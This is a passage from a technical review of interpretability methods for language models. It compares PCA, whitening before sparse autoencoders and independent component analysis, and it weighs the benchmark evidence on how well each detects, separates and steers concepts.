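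Within each region, as with whitened data, the axes can be rotated freely, because replacing W_k with W_kQ, for any orthogonal matrix Q, leaves the covariance unchanged. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret each region's subspace as a whole rather than its individual axes.

### AxBench and the verdict of the 2026 survey

In their survey, Barez and colleagues are fairly skeptical of PCA as a way to extract features. They argue that much of the interesting information in activations depends on region or context, which overall variance cannot capture, and that real features overlap and correlate, while principal components must be orthogonal. They acknowledge that PCA can locate variables better than SAEs in some settings, but find that it generally does worse than simple supervised methods. They recommend PCA for small-scale work and as a baseline.

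Part of the survey's evidence comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a direction can detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. The detection score is the AUROC. For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on how well it follows the instruction and on whether it includes the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

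| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

PCA does poorly at both tasks, but this is a much narrower test of it than the causal-variable benchmark. Wu and colleagues take activations from texts that contain the concept, subtract the average of those activations, and use only the first principal component. If the concept shifts all of the activations by the same vector, subtracting the average removes that shift, and the first component reflects only the remaining differences between the texts.

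Including texts without the concept did not significantly change PCA's results. In a balanced set, a concept that shifts half of the activations by a distance *a* adds variance *a*²/4 along its direction. The first component will align with that direction only if this exceeds the variance from everything else, such as topic or position, and for most concepts it probably does not. A lower-ranked component could still match the concept well, but the benchmark did not test this.

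The linear classifier detects concepts almost perfectly but steers slightly worse than PCA, so a high detection score does not guarantee good steering. The direction that best distinguishes two sets of activations need not be one that the later layers respond to in the intended way.

SAEs have since improved on their earlier result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that poorly chosen and labeled features had limited the SAEs' performance. They matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. The selected features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, did in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from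 the old labels and prompting also scored higher with the new, simpler ones. Even so, choosing better features clearly helped, and a better choice might also help principal components, which Jørgensen and Hansen did not test.

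## Whitening before training a sparse autoencoder

The benchmarks above compare PCA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as alternatives, but researchers can also combine them by whitening a layer's activations and then training an SAE on the result. Whitening then only has to make the sources easier for the SAE to find.

### More sources than dimensions

In the earlier example of three sources in two neurons, x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃, no linear component could isolate any source. The same is generally true of any layer with more sources than its d dimensions. To isolate one source, a component's weights must be orthogonal to the directions of all the others. There are at least d others, and unless they all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, they span the whole space, so only zero weights are orthogonal to all of them. Whitened scores are also linear components, so they have the same limit.

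An SAE is meant to get around this limit by assuming that few sources are active at once. Suppose each of the three sources is independently 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. An activation of (1, 1) then means either that s₃ is active alone (about 0.98% of inputs) or that s₁ and s₂ are active together (about 0.01%), so choosing s₃ is right 99% of the time. The SAE's sparsity penalty also favours s₃. If each dictionary direction has length one, s₃ alone needs a coefficient of 1.41, while s₁ and s₂ need coefficients that add up to 2. But if s₁ and s₂ usually occurred together, the penalty would favour the wrong explanation.

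Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder cannot always distinguish s₃ from the other two sources. The direction of s₃ is the sum of their directions, so any encoder weights that respond positively to s₃ also respond positively to s₁ or s₂. A large value of one of those can therefore produce the same response as s₃. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for on-off sources with Gaussian noise. If a source's direction is neither parallel nor at right angles to another's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the correct probability that the source is active. With more sources than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The paper's method replaces the encoder with repeated updates, in which evidence for one feature lowers the estimates for features that overlap with it.

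### Why the sparsest solution can be wrong

Sarawatula and Klindt, in a study first released in November 2025, illustrate the case for whitening with two sources in two dimensions. They use a random matrix to mix 10,000 points drawn from heavy-tailed sources, then try every pair of dictionary directions on a grid of 1,024 angles per direction. For each pair, they measure sparsity by the average magnitude of the coefficients, and they also measure how closely the directions match the true ones. The sparsest pairs match the true directions only after whitening.

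The two-neuron example used throughout, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, has the same problem. The values below are the average sum of the absolute coefficients when both sources have Laplace distributions with variance one, where lower values mean sparser coefficients.

| Dictionary directions | Before whitening | After whitening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True source directions | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Principal axes | 1.66 | 1.49 |

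Before whitening, the principal axes look sparser than the true directions, even though each axis mixes both sources. Because the true directions are only 45° apart, some activations need large coefficients that partly cancel. For example, reaching (−1, 1) requires s₁ = −2 and s₂ = 1. Whitening makes the true directions perpendicular, so their contributions no longer cancel, and they become the sparsest of all possible pairs.

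Whitening is unnecessary if the sources are never active at the same time. Each activation then lies along one true direction, so a single coefficient equal to the activation's length can represent it. No dictionary of unit-length directions can achieve a smaller sum of coefficients. Whitening therefore helps most when sources overlap in time.

The simulation also has only as many sources as dimensions, a case where ICA's search after whitening would work too. With more sources, whitening cannot put all their directions at right angles, but it may still help. In the three-source example, it turns directions at 0°, 45° and 90° into three lines spaced 60° apart. The sparsity penalty for the wrong explanation of (1, 1) is then twice that for the right one, up from 1.41 times.

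### Training with and without whitening

Sarawatula and Klindt trained ReLU and Top-K SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU SAEs had the usual penalty on the size of the coefficients, at one of three strengths. The Top-K SAEs had no penalty and kept only the k largest coefficients for each token, with k set to 80 or 160. Each type came in two dictionary sizes, and training used 500 million tokens. They report 40 configurations (24 ReLU and 16 Top-K), each trained with and without whitening, but the settings they list give only 20 such pairs, so 40 is more likely the total number of SAEs.

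The researchers estimated the covariance matrix from 20,480 activations for Pythia and 32,768 for Gemma. Gemma's sample has only about 14 activations per dimension. Even if these were independent Gaussian samples, the variance of new activations after whitening would range from about 0.6 to 1.9 across directions, so the SAE's inputs were only roughly white.

They scored the SAEs with a benchmark that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEBench*. Three of its measures concern how well the learned features separate concepts:

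- **Sparse probing** picks the one feature that best distinguishes examples with a concept from examples without it, and reports how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that feature alone. There are 35 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects such as professions, languages and news topics.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong cue, such as gender when it should detect profession. The test sets the 20 features most associated with the wrong cue to zero, without retraining the classifier. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains the scale: 1 means that this recovers all the accuracy lost to the false cue, and 0 means that it recovers none.
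- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses one classifier for each of several classes. It sets the 20 features most relevant to one class to zero, then subtracts the average fall in the other classifiers' accuracy from the fall in that class's own. A score of 0.10 is a difference of ten percentage points.

SCR and TPP do change features, but they measure the effect on separately trained classifiers, without running the language model's later layers. A high score is therefore evidence that an SAE separates information about two concepts, but does not show whether the model uses them separately. SAEBench's version of the RAVEL test, which uses facts about cities, does run the model, but the whitening study did not include it.

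The table shows the average scores. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

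All the changes for ReLU SAEs are statistically significant. For Top-K SAEs, the gain in probing and the loss in explained variance are significant, but the changes in SCR and TPP are not. The significance tests cover only two layers of two fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of how whitening would perform on other layers or models.

### The gains in SCR and TPP

Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% rise in TPP, but the percentage is so large because the score started near zero. The score rose by about eight percentage points and ended below the 0.141 that Top-K SAEs reached without whitening. The same is true of SCR. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that ReLU SAEs do worse on both measures than every other design they tested. On these two measures, whitening mainly narrowed the gap between a weak design and a better one.

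Whitening may also have changed the number of active features in the ReLU SAEs. It rescales every direction by its standard deviation, so the same penalty strength can leave more or fewer features active than before. Sarawatula and Klindt do not report this number for their ReLU SAEs, but many SAEBench scores depend on it, and TPP in particular favours SAEs with more than 400 active features per token. The gains in SCR and TPP disappear in Top-K SAEs, which fix the number in advance. However, explained variance fell by almost the same amount in both types, and one might expect a smaller fall in the ReLU SAEs if many more of their features had become active. Testing this explanation requires a comparison of ReLU SAEs matched for sparsity.

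TPP and SCR also have bigger problems, and Chanin (2026) recommended against using either after auditing the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Part of the audit used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which have 16,384 known features, so the true quality of each SAE was known. When the tests removed ten features, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAE recovered the true directions. SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but it still ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and its correlation turned negative when the test removed 50 or more features. The whitening study removed 20 features. With real activations, both scores could fall during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

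### The gain in sparse probing

Sparse probing did much better in the audit. When the probe used a single feature, its score had a correlation with true quality of 0.70 on tasks that matched one of the known features and about 0.5 on tasks that combined several. Chanin estimated that a single comparison between two SAEs is reliable only if their scores differ by at least 0.035. Whitening raised the score by an average of about 0.055 over many pairs, and the gain was nearly the same for both types of SAE. The Top-K comparison also held the number of active features fixed. This is good evidence that whitening made some concepts easier to read from one feature, at least in these two layers.

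It is not evidence that the whitened components themselves correspond to those concepts. An SAE's encoder and decoder can compensate for any rotation of their inputs, and rotating the dictionary directions leaves their lengths and the coefficients unchanged. The best dictionary, expressed in the original neurons, is therefore the same after PCA, ZCA or any other version of whitening, so it does not depend on which axes whitening returns.

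For Top-K SAEs, even the rescaling has a limited role. Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they compute the reconstruction error, so the encoder and decoder could absorb the whole whitening matrix and produce nearly the same reconstructions as an ordinary SAE. Whitening still changes where training starts, how it proceeds, and the units in which the SAE compares features to pick the largest k, so one or more of these must explain the gain in probing. This fits the researchers' explanation that whitening makes the search easier, though they demonstrated that only in two dimensions.

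Running the same probing test on single principal components would be a useful control. Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 for probing on individual dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, well below the SAEs, but they give no figure for PCA.

### Amplified noise and one dominant direction

Whitening multiplies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 by ten, whether it carries a rare concept or only noise. This may help an SAE learn features that matter but contribute little variance, like the small components in the x² example. It may also lead the SAE to use some of its features to represent noise, which is how Sarawatula and Klindt explain the loss in reconstruction. *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives this explanation some support from a different kind of test. ZCA whitening lowered a score for the stability of a representation from 0.98 to 0.50, which the paper describes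 as consistent with amplified noise.

A second explanation for the loss is that one direction has extreme variance. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous activations, which put most of a layer's variance along the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Top-K SAEs with 64 active features on four models, with and without whitening. They measured reconstruction error both in total and outside the first component.

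| Model | Variance in first component | Change in total error | Change in error outside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 97% | +13% | −2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | +5% | −1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | +142% | −39% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | +12% | +1% |

Whitening raised the total error in every model, which agrees with the fall in explained variance in the earlier study. But most or all of the increase was along the first component, including about nine tenths of it in Gemma. If the same happened in the earlier study, the fall in explained variance overstates how much information whitening lost outside that component.

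When Delisle and Tan replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, whitening made predictions slightly worse in GPT-2 and Pythia, improved them in Qwen, and barely changed them in Gemma.

Qwen was the only model in which whitening greatly reduced the error outside the first component, and a far simpler treatment worked nearly as well on that model. Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same total number of coefficients, this cut the error outside that component by 38% and also lowered the total error. So in the one model where whitening clearly improved reconstruction, almost all of the benefit may have come from handling a single direction.

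That probably doesn't explain the gain in probing. In a separate test with 20 features, removing the first component changed average probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Delisle and Tan did not run probing on their whitened SAEs, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier study's main finding.

Whitening can also prevent "dead" features, the learned directions that never become active on any input. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that centring (subtracting the average activation), which is only the first step of whitening, prevents most of them. In the layers they chose to represent each model, the one exception was in Evo1, a model of genomes, where 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. There, 73% of the features were still dead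 at the start of training after centring, but none were after whitening. The language models they tested could all support SAEs with no dead features, and centring made little difference in Pythia, so dead features probably don't explain the gain in probing. Comparing centring alone, removal of the first component and full whitening, with the same number of active features in each, could show which step produces the gain.

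## Independent component analysis of language models

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses non-Gaussianity to choose the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied it to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. PCA whitening and ICA differ only by a rotation, so comparing them on the same activations tests whether the choice of axes matters. ICA also needs little data. Liu and Han fitted each layer on one million activations, while Google trained each sparse autoencoder in its public Gemma collection on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

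### How FastICA chooses the axes

FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, searches for an orthogonal matrix W whose rows w give the component scores wᵀz, where z is a whitened activation. It measures non-Gaussianity using the average of log cosh(wᵀz). For scores with variance one, this average is 0.375 if they are Gaussian, 0.338 if they have a Laplace distribution, and 0.434 if they are −1 or 1 with equal probability. FastICA chooses W to move these averages as far as possible from 0.375. Kurtosis would also work but is much more sensitive to outliers, because a score of 10 adds 10,000 to a sum of fourth powers and only 9.3 to a sum of log cosh.

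The algorithm starts from arbitrary directions and repeats three steps:

1. Replace each direction w with E[z tanh(wᵀz)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀz)]w, where E is the average over activations.
2. Adjust the new directions so that they are again orthogonal and of length one.
3. Measure how far each direction has turned since the last round, ignoring its sign. Stop when none has turned by more than a set threshold, which for Liu and Han is less than one degree.

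ICA produces a reading map, which turns an activation into component scores, and a writing map, which turns scores back into an activation. In the two-neuron example, ICA reads s₁ along (1, −1), but changing s₁ moves the activation along (1, 0).

### Why FastICA failed on language models

Two properties of language models make the standard algorithm unreliable. A few tokens have enormous activations, which distort the whitening and slow the search for a rotation. A small number of directions also keep turning or swing back and forth, and the usual stopping rule rejects the whole layer unless every direction has settled.

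Liu and Han made three changes:

- They divide every activation by its length before centring and whitening.
- If the strict rule fails, they accept a layer when at least 95% of its components have settled. They keep the others but mark them as unstable.
- If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 small's 12 layers passed under the first two changes.

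| Activations used | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, 95% rule | Normalised, 95% rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raise the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. But with 100,000 activations, normalising makes no difference to the number of accepted layers.

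FastICA can also settle on a direction that isn't meaningful. With 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, there is a direction along which a single typical activation supplies about 77% of the variance. This direction is extremely non-Gaussian, so FastICA may settle on it even though it represents only one token. With a million activations, the share falls below 0.1%, so the last row is the most reliable.

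A later release for the same model, *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, includes all 768 components for every layer, fitted on 5.5 million tokens. The fitting ran for exactly 20 iterations on each layer, which looks like a preset limit, so the release is not evidence that the fit now converges on all 12 layers.

### Kurtosis as a sign of interpretability

Liu and Han expected interpretable directions to respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest. Such directions have high kurtosis. For example, an on-off variable that is on for 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 95.

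Kurtosis was measured in every layer for random directions, the directions of public SAEs, and ICA's directions. Random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions had higher kurtosis, and ICA's had the highest. ICA's result is expected, because the method searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because it uses the directions ICA reads with but the decoder directions SAEs write with. The difference between SAE and random directions is more informative, because the SAEs were not trained to find non-Gaussian directions. However, a penalty that keeps most features off should tend to produce them.

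The link to interpretability had some earlier support. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scored SAE features by how well a language model could predict their activity from a short description. This score correlated weakly with kurtosis (0.24 in their text, 0.15 in their table), but its correlation with variance, by which PCA ranks its components, was only 0.02.

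Kurtosis also favours a particular kind of pattern. For each ICA component, Liu and Han cut the text before a strongly activating token down to its last few tokens, and found the shortest piece that still made the component one of the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. These examples show the range:

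| Model | Label | Average tokens needed | Excess kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | The word "after" | 1 | 298 |
| Gemma | The word "data" | 1 | 234 |
| GPT-2 small | Language about video games | 3.2 | 31 |
| Gemma | Discussion of immigration policy | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Gemma | A time expression, then a change | 6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen | A memorised string in code | 11 or more | 184 |

The last row is an exception, and the annotators had little confidence in its label. Ranking components by kurtosis generally puts detectors for single words first and broader topics much later. Narrow patterns are easier to describe from a few top examples, which may be why kurtosis correlates with interpretability scores. Kurtosis is a poor measure of how much a component matters to the network.

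### Labelling 150 components

To find out whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model, counting only those that had settled. Expert annotators read the text where each component was strongest, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences to test it. For the "after" component, "The puppy ran after the ball" gave a score of −22.7, the strongest of any component at that word. Replacing "after" with "through" gave 1.5. (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.)

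The annotators found a label for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of those labels. Single words were the most common type (54 components), followed by short phrases (33) and sentence-level patterns (20). A second expert then wrote new test sentences for each of the 127 and scored the labels from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and gave 112 of the 127 a score of at least 8.

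These numbers are impressive, but the second expert saw the first label before testing it, and the annotators did not apply the same procedure to principal components or random directions. Annotators who can rewrite a label until it fits might also find labels for many of those components and directions.

Six of the eight components without a label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with one of the 127 labelled with high confidence. The ICA theorem allows at most one Gaussian source, so nearly Gaussian components may be arbitrary mixtures of one another, which would make them hard to label.

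### One word in four contexts

Liu and Han also followed the word "bank" through a paragraph that uses it four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a riverbank. In GPT-2's input embeddings, which depend only on the token, all four occurrences have the same components, with labels such as "Bank, Mortgage" and "Letter B". In later layers, the components differ between occurrences. After "sitting on the grassy", the strongest components at "bank" concern water, places and body posture.

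The last "bank" is a river bank, but its components in the later layers include "Financial" and "Investment". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and the text up to that point mentions "counters, accounts, and vaults", while the river comes only afterwards. So the components reflect the information available to the model at that token. No single component separates the two meanings, and each use of the word has its own mixture of topic, grammar and spelling components.

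One component in layer 6 tracks the financial topic across a whole sentence, with high scores at "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". A detector for the word "bank" would have responded only once. However, these results show only which text gets high scores. Liu and Han did not change the component to test whether GPT-2 would then process the sentence differently.

### Probing against PCA and SAEs

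The most direct comparison between ICA and PCA uses sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few features. Liu and Han ran it on eight datasets and two layers of each model. They split every ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative side so the classifier could use either.

The paper presents the results as curves without listing the numbers. In all three models, ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with public SAEs, which have many more features. It also beat ITDA, another method that avoids most of the compute needed to train SAEs. In layer 12 of Gemma, ICA did better than two smaller SAE dictionaries, so the number of features alone does not explain its performance.

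ICA's lead over PCA with a few components is good evidence that the rotation matters. Complete sets of PCA and ICA components span the same space and so contain the same information, which means that ICA leads because its axes concentrate the tested concepts better. However, the comparison isolates the rotation only if PCA also used length-normalised activations and whitened scores. The test selects features by the difference between their class averages, so unequal variances would affect which features it selects.

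A tie between ICA and SAEs on sparse probing is harder to interpret, because SAEs with random features can match trained ones on that task, according to a 2026 finding that Chanin cites. Comparing ICA with a random rotation of the whitened activations would show how much of ICA's performance comes from searching for non-Gaussian directions.

### Removing components

Liu and Han's second test was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which removes the features most relevant to one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. ICA scored higher than public SAEs in all three models when the test removed a small or moderate number of features, but the SAEs matched and sometimes exceeded its scores when more were removed. The project's page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, reports that ICA's side effects grow when the test removes 500 features. For GPT-2,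 that is about a third of the features available, counting the positive and negative sides of its 768 components separately.

ICA leads where TPP is least reliable. Chanin ran the test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. When the test removed 50 features, the score averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. Noise alone probably would not favour ICA in three different models. But TPP also fails to track the true quality of artificial SAEs when it removes only ten features, and averaging more runs cannot fix that. Liu and Han acknowledge the problem and advise against relying on TPP alone.

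They left PCA out of this test because ICA and SAEs had done best in probing. Cunningham and colleagues had included PCA but not ICA in theirs. They copied components from one prompt's activations into another's and found that producing a given change in Pythia-410M's output took fewer SAE features than principal components. Neither study therefore compares PCA with ICA by intervention.

### How much ICA and SAEs overlap

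For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE direction closest to its writing direction. From the components they had labelled, they then picked the ones with the lowest, median and highest overlap in each model:

| Model | Lowest cosine | Median cosine | Highest cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

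Some overlap would occur by chance. With about 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the one nearest to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it. With 16,000 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the figure is about 0.09. The medians are therefore far above chance, and the lowest values are near it.

The median example in GPT-2 is the "after" component. At the token where this component is strongest, its nearest SAE feature is the most active SAE feature, so both methods have found a direction that responds to this "after". But the two directions have a cosine of 0.44, so they are 64° apart. Pushing an activation along one would change it quite differently from pushing it along the other, so a label that fits both is not enough to predict what an intervention would do.

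Public labels for SAE features can also be misleading. The SAE feature closest to a Gemma component labelled "female-centered narrative" has a public label about encouragement. Its activation is 99.5 for a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel and beauty, 77.0 for the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 for a man who is passionate about cars, football and video games. Liu and Han conclude that gender describes the feature better than encouragement. The feature seems to respond to something broader than gender, since changing the interests lowered its activation more than changing the pronoun.

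### The earlier verdict on ICA

Barez and colleagues describe an earlier conclusion that ICA brought no gain over SAEs, and Liu and Han's reply to it. The conclusion dates from 2023, when a first report, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, found that neither PCA nor ICA directions in an MLP layer of Pythia-70M were easier to interpret than neurons. The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were not noticeably better than neurons.

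Cunningham and colleagues then compared 150 features per method in the same model's residual stream. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from five pieces of text, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. SAE features scored highest overall, followed by ICA. ICA was comparable to the SAE in layer 4 and only slightly behind it in the final layer. ICA did better in this comparison than the later verdict suggests.

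Liu and Han object that the 2023 comparison used a standard version of FastICA, which often fails to converge on language models and may return few usable components. They also object that earlier studies had not tested ICA systematically with human annotators or with benchmarks such as sparse probing. The first objection is plausible because FastICA failed to converge on many GPT-2 layers without Liu and Han's changes. A lack of data probably did not cause any failure in the 2023 comparison, since Cunningham and colleagues used about four million residual-stream activations, more than Liu and Han did. But Liu and Han did not repeat that comparison with their improved method, so they have not shown that a better fit would have changed the result.

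### From components to mechanisms

Like PCA, ICA uses nothing from the later layers. Its labels describe when a component is active, which can be a very poor guide to what the component does, as the earlier example of a neuron that pushes a language model towards the word "John" shows. The swapping test from the causal-variable benchmark would be more informative. One could train a mask over ICA components, as Mueller and colleagues did for principal components, and compare the two on the same prompts. *Future projects*, the project's list of open questions, includes steering a model with ICA components as something still to test.

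ICA can also split one source across several components. At the first "bank" in layer 12 of Gemma, two of the five strongest components are labeled "Early Document", meaning that both respond near the start of a text. If both labels are right, token position is spread over two components, much as it is over several principal components in GPT-2.

ICA also returns at most d components, which is too few for a layer in superposition. *Future projects* suggests fitting ICA on different kinds of text and combining the results. This might work if each kind of text involves only some of the sources, but it would also require a way to tell new sources from new mixtures of the old ones. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, warn that some components may contain only noise, because ICA returns as many as one asks for, and that every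 run gives slightly different results.

ICA's assumption that components are independent is probably false for language. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, ran ICA on 300-dimensional word embeddings and multiplied the squared scores of pairs of components. If two components are independent, this product averages 1. The average was 1.93 for the components about dishes and beer, 2.00 for "Greek" and "goddess", and 0.99 for dishes and "scholars and statesmen". Names such as Demeter and Hephaestus score highly on both the Greek and the goddess components.

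A language model was asked which of two components was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the component most dependent on the third 69% of the time, and the one picked from the least dependent components 27% of the time. So the remaining dependence partly reflects meaning, but it may be weak. If two components each have an excess kurtosis of 20, a product of 1.93 corresponds to a correlation of 0.04 between their squares.

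Components like these can still be useful, since being Greek and being a goddess are different properties even if many words involve both. But the theorem no longer guarantees that ICA has found the true sources. Correlated sources make the problem worse, as ICA's poor results on image encoders with correlated factors showed. Such correlations are common in text, and the Gemma feature that mixes gender with interests is one example.

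## Correlated concepts in text: separation compared with control

In ordinary text, the exact correlation between two concepts is unknown, so it is hard to tell how much the correlation harms a method. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own sentences. They asked whether each feature that interpretability methods find tracks a single concept, and whether changing the feature changes only that concept.

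They did not test PCA, but their results are still relevant to it because the features they tested passed stricter tests of separation than zero covariance. If those features do not give separate control, zero covariance is no reason to expect separate control from principal components. How well principal components would do in the same experiment is unknown.

### Sentences with four known concepts

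The dataset has 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, all generated at random from a grammar. Each sentence is labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is labeled passive, past, neutral and news.

The concepts are uncorrelated by default. The researchers correlated two of them by oversampling sentences that combine both, which in most experiments were science sentences with positive sentiment. A method given only the sentences cannot distinguish this oversampling from a hidden common cause that makes a text both scientific and positive. The correlation settings range from 0 to 1. The concepts are always uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that confuses the two concepts scores worse there.

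The highest correlation settings, 0.9 and 1.0, are doubtful. Mueller and colleagues write that sentiment stays evenly distributed outside science. If so, and if the four domains are equally common, the correlation between "science" and "positive" cannot exceed 0.58, even if every science sentence is positive. Making science sentences more common can raise this limit only to 0.82. Either the sampling differed from this description, or these settings are not ordinary correlations.

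The language models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and the researchers left both unchanged. The correlation therefore affected only the methods that learned from the models' activations:

- ReLU and Top-K sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the two types in the whitening study.
- SpADE, an SAE whose features depend on the distance between an activation and a learned point. It can capture concepts that no flat boundary separates.
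- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences, so that their features stand for changes in concepts.
- Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the labels, one for each value of each concept.

For comparison, the researchers also scored plain neurons, an untrained SAE and public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

### How much correlation the methods tolerate

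For each concept value, the first test finds the feature whose activity correlates with it most strongly in the training sentences. It then measures that correlation on the test sentences and averages over the concepts. This average, the mean correlation coefficient, is 1 if every concept has a feature that correlates perfectly with it.

Probes did best, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation reached 0.9. Probe and SpADE scores held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs were the best of the methods that use no labels, and the SSAEs' scores stayed the same up to a correlation of 1.0. Correlating past tense with passive voice instead produced much the same pattern.

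The SSAE result agrees with the theory behind that method, but it is odd. If two concepts always occurred together, no two sentences would differ in only one of them, and Mueller and colleagues say that no method can separate such concepts without further assumptions. The sampling may explain the result. If positive sentences remained common in other domains, the data still contained many examples of one concept without the other.

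If two concepts have equal variances and perpendicular directions, and nothing else varies, PCA returns their sum and difference at any positive training correlation, however small. On uncorrelated test sentences, the sum and difference each have a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with each concept. ZCA whitening, which keeps its components close to the original variables, would do much better if each concept had its own neuron. On the same test sentences, its components would have a correlation of 0.97 with their concepts after training at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.85 after training at 0.9. In this example, then, requiring zero covariance does little harm at moderate correlations, and most of PCA's loss comes from its choice of axes.

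### One concept per feature, ten features per concept

To find out why the scores fell short of 1, Mueller and colleagues used an extended version of DCI, the score from the experiments on image encoders. Besides disentanglement, it measures completeness, which is high when each concept depends on only one feature. It also measures whether a classifier can predict the concepts from the features, and how simple that classifier can be.

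All the SAEs scored high on every measure except completeness. Most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Probe performance generally levelled off once a probe could use about ten features.

ReLU SAEs were an exception, as their probes were still improving between 10 and 50 features. But these SAEs were barely sparse, with about half of their features active at a time in Gemma, compared with 0.6% for the Top-K SAEs. Their results are therefore a poor guide to the SAEs researchers normally use.

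### Steering one feature at a time

The scores so far describe when a feature is active. To find out what it does, Mueller and colleagues changed it:

1. For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, pick the feature whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Run the language model on a sentence. At the layer under study, set the feature to five times its highest value in the training data, then convert the features back into an activation. Add back the part of the original activation that the SAE could not reconstruct.
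3. Let any remaining layers run, and use a probe on the last layer to estimate the log-odds of every concept value.
4. Compare these with the log-odds without steering.

Two scores summarise the result. *Selectivity* is the size of a feature's effect on its own concept value, divided by the sum of its effects on the values of all other concepts. *Independence*, which here is causal rather than statistical, is the size of the effect of a value's own feature on that value, divided by the sum of the effects of the other concepts' features on it. Neither score has an upper limit, and a score of 1 means that the intended effect equals all the unintended ones combined.

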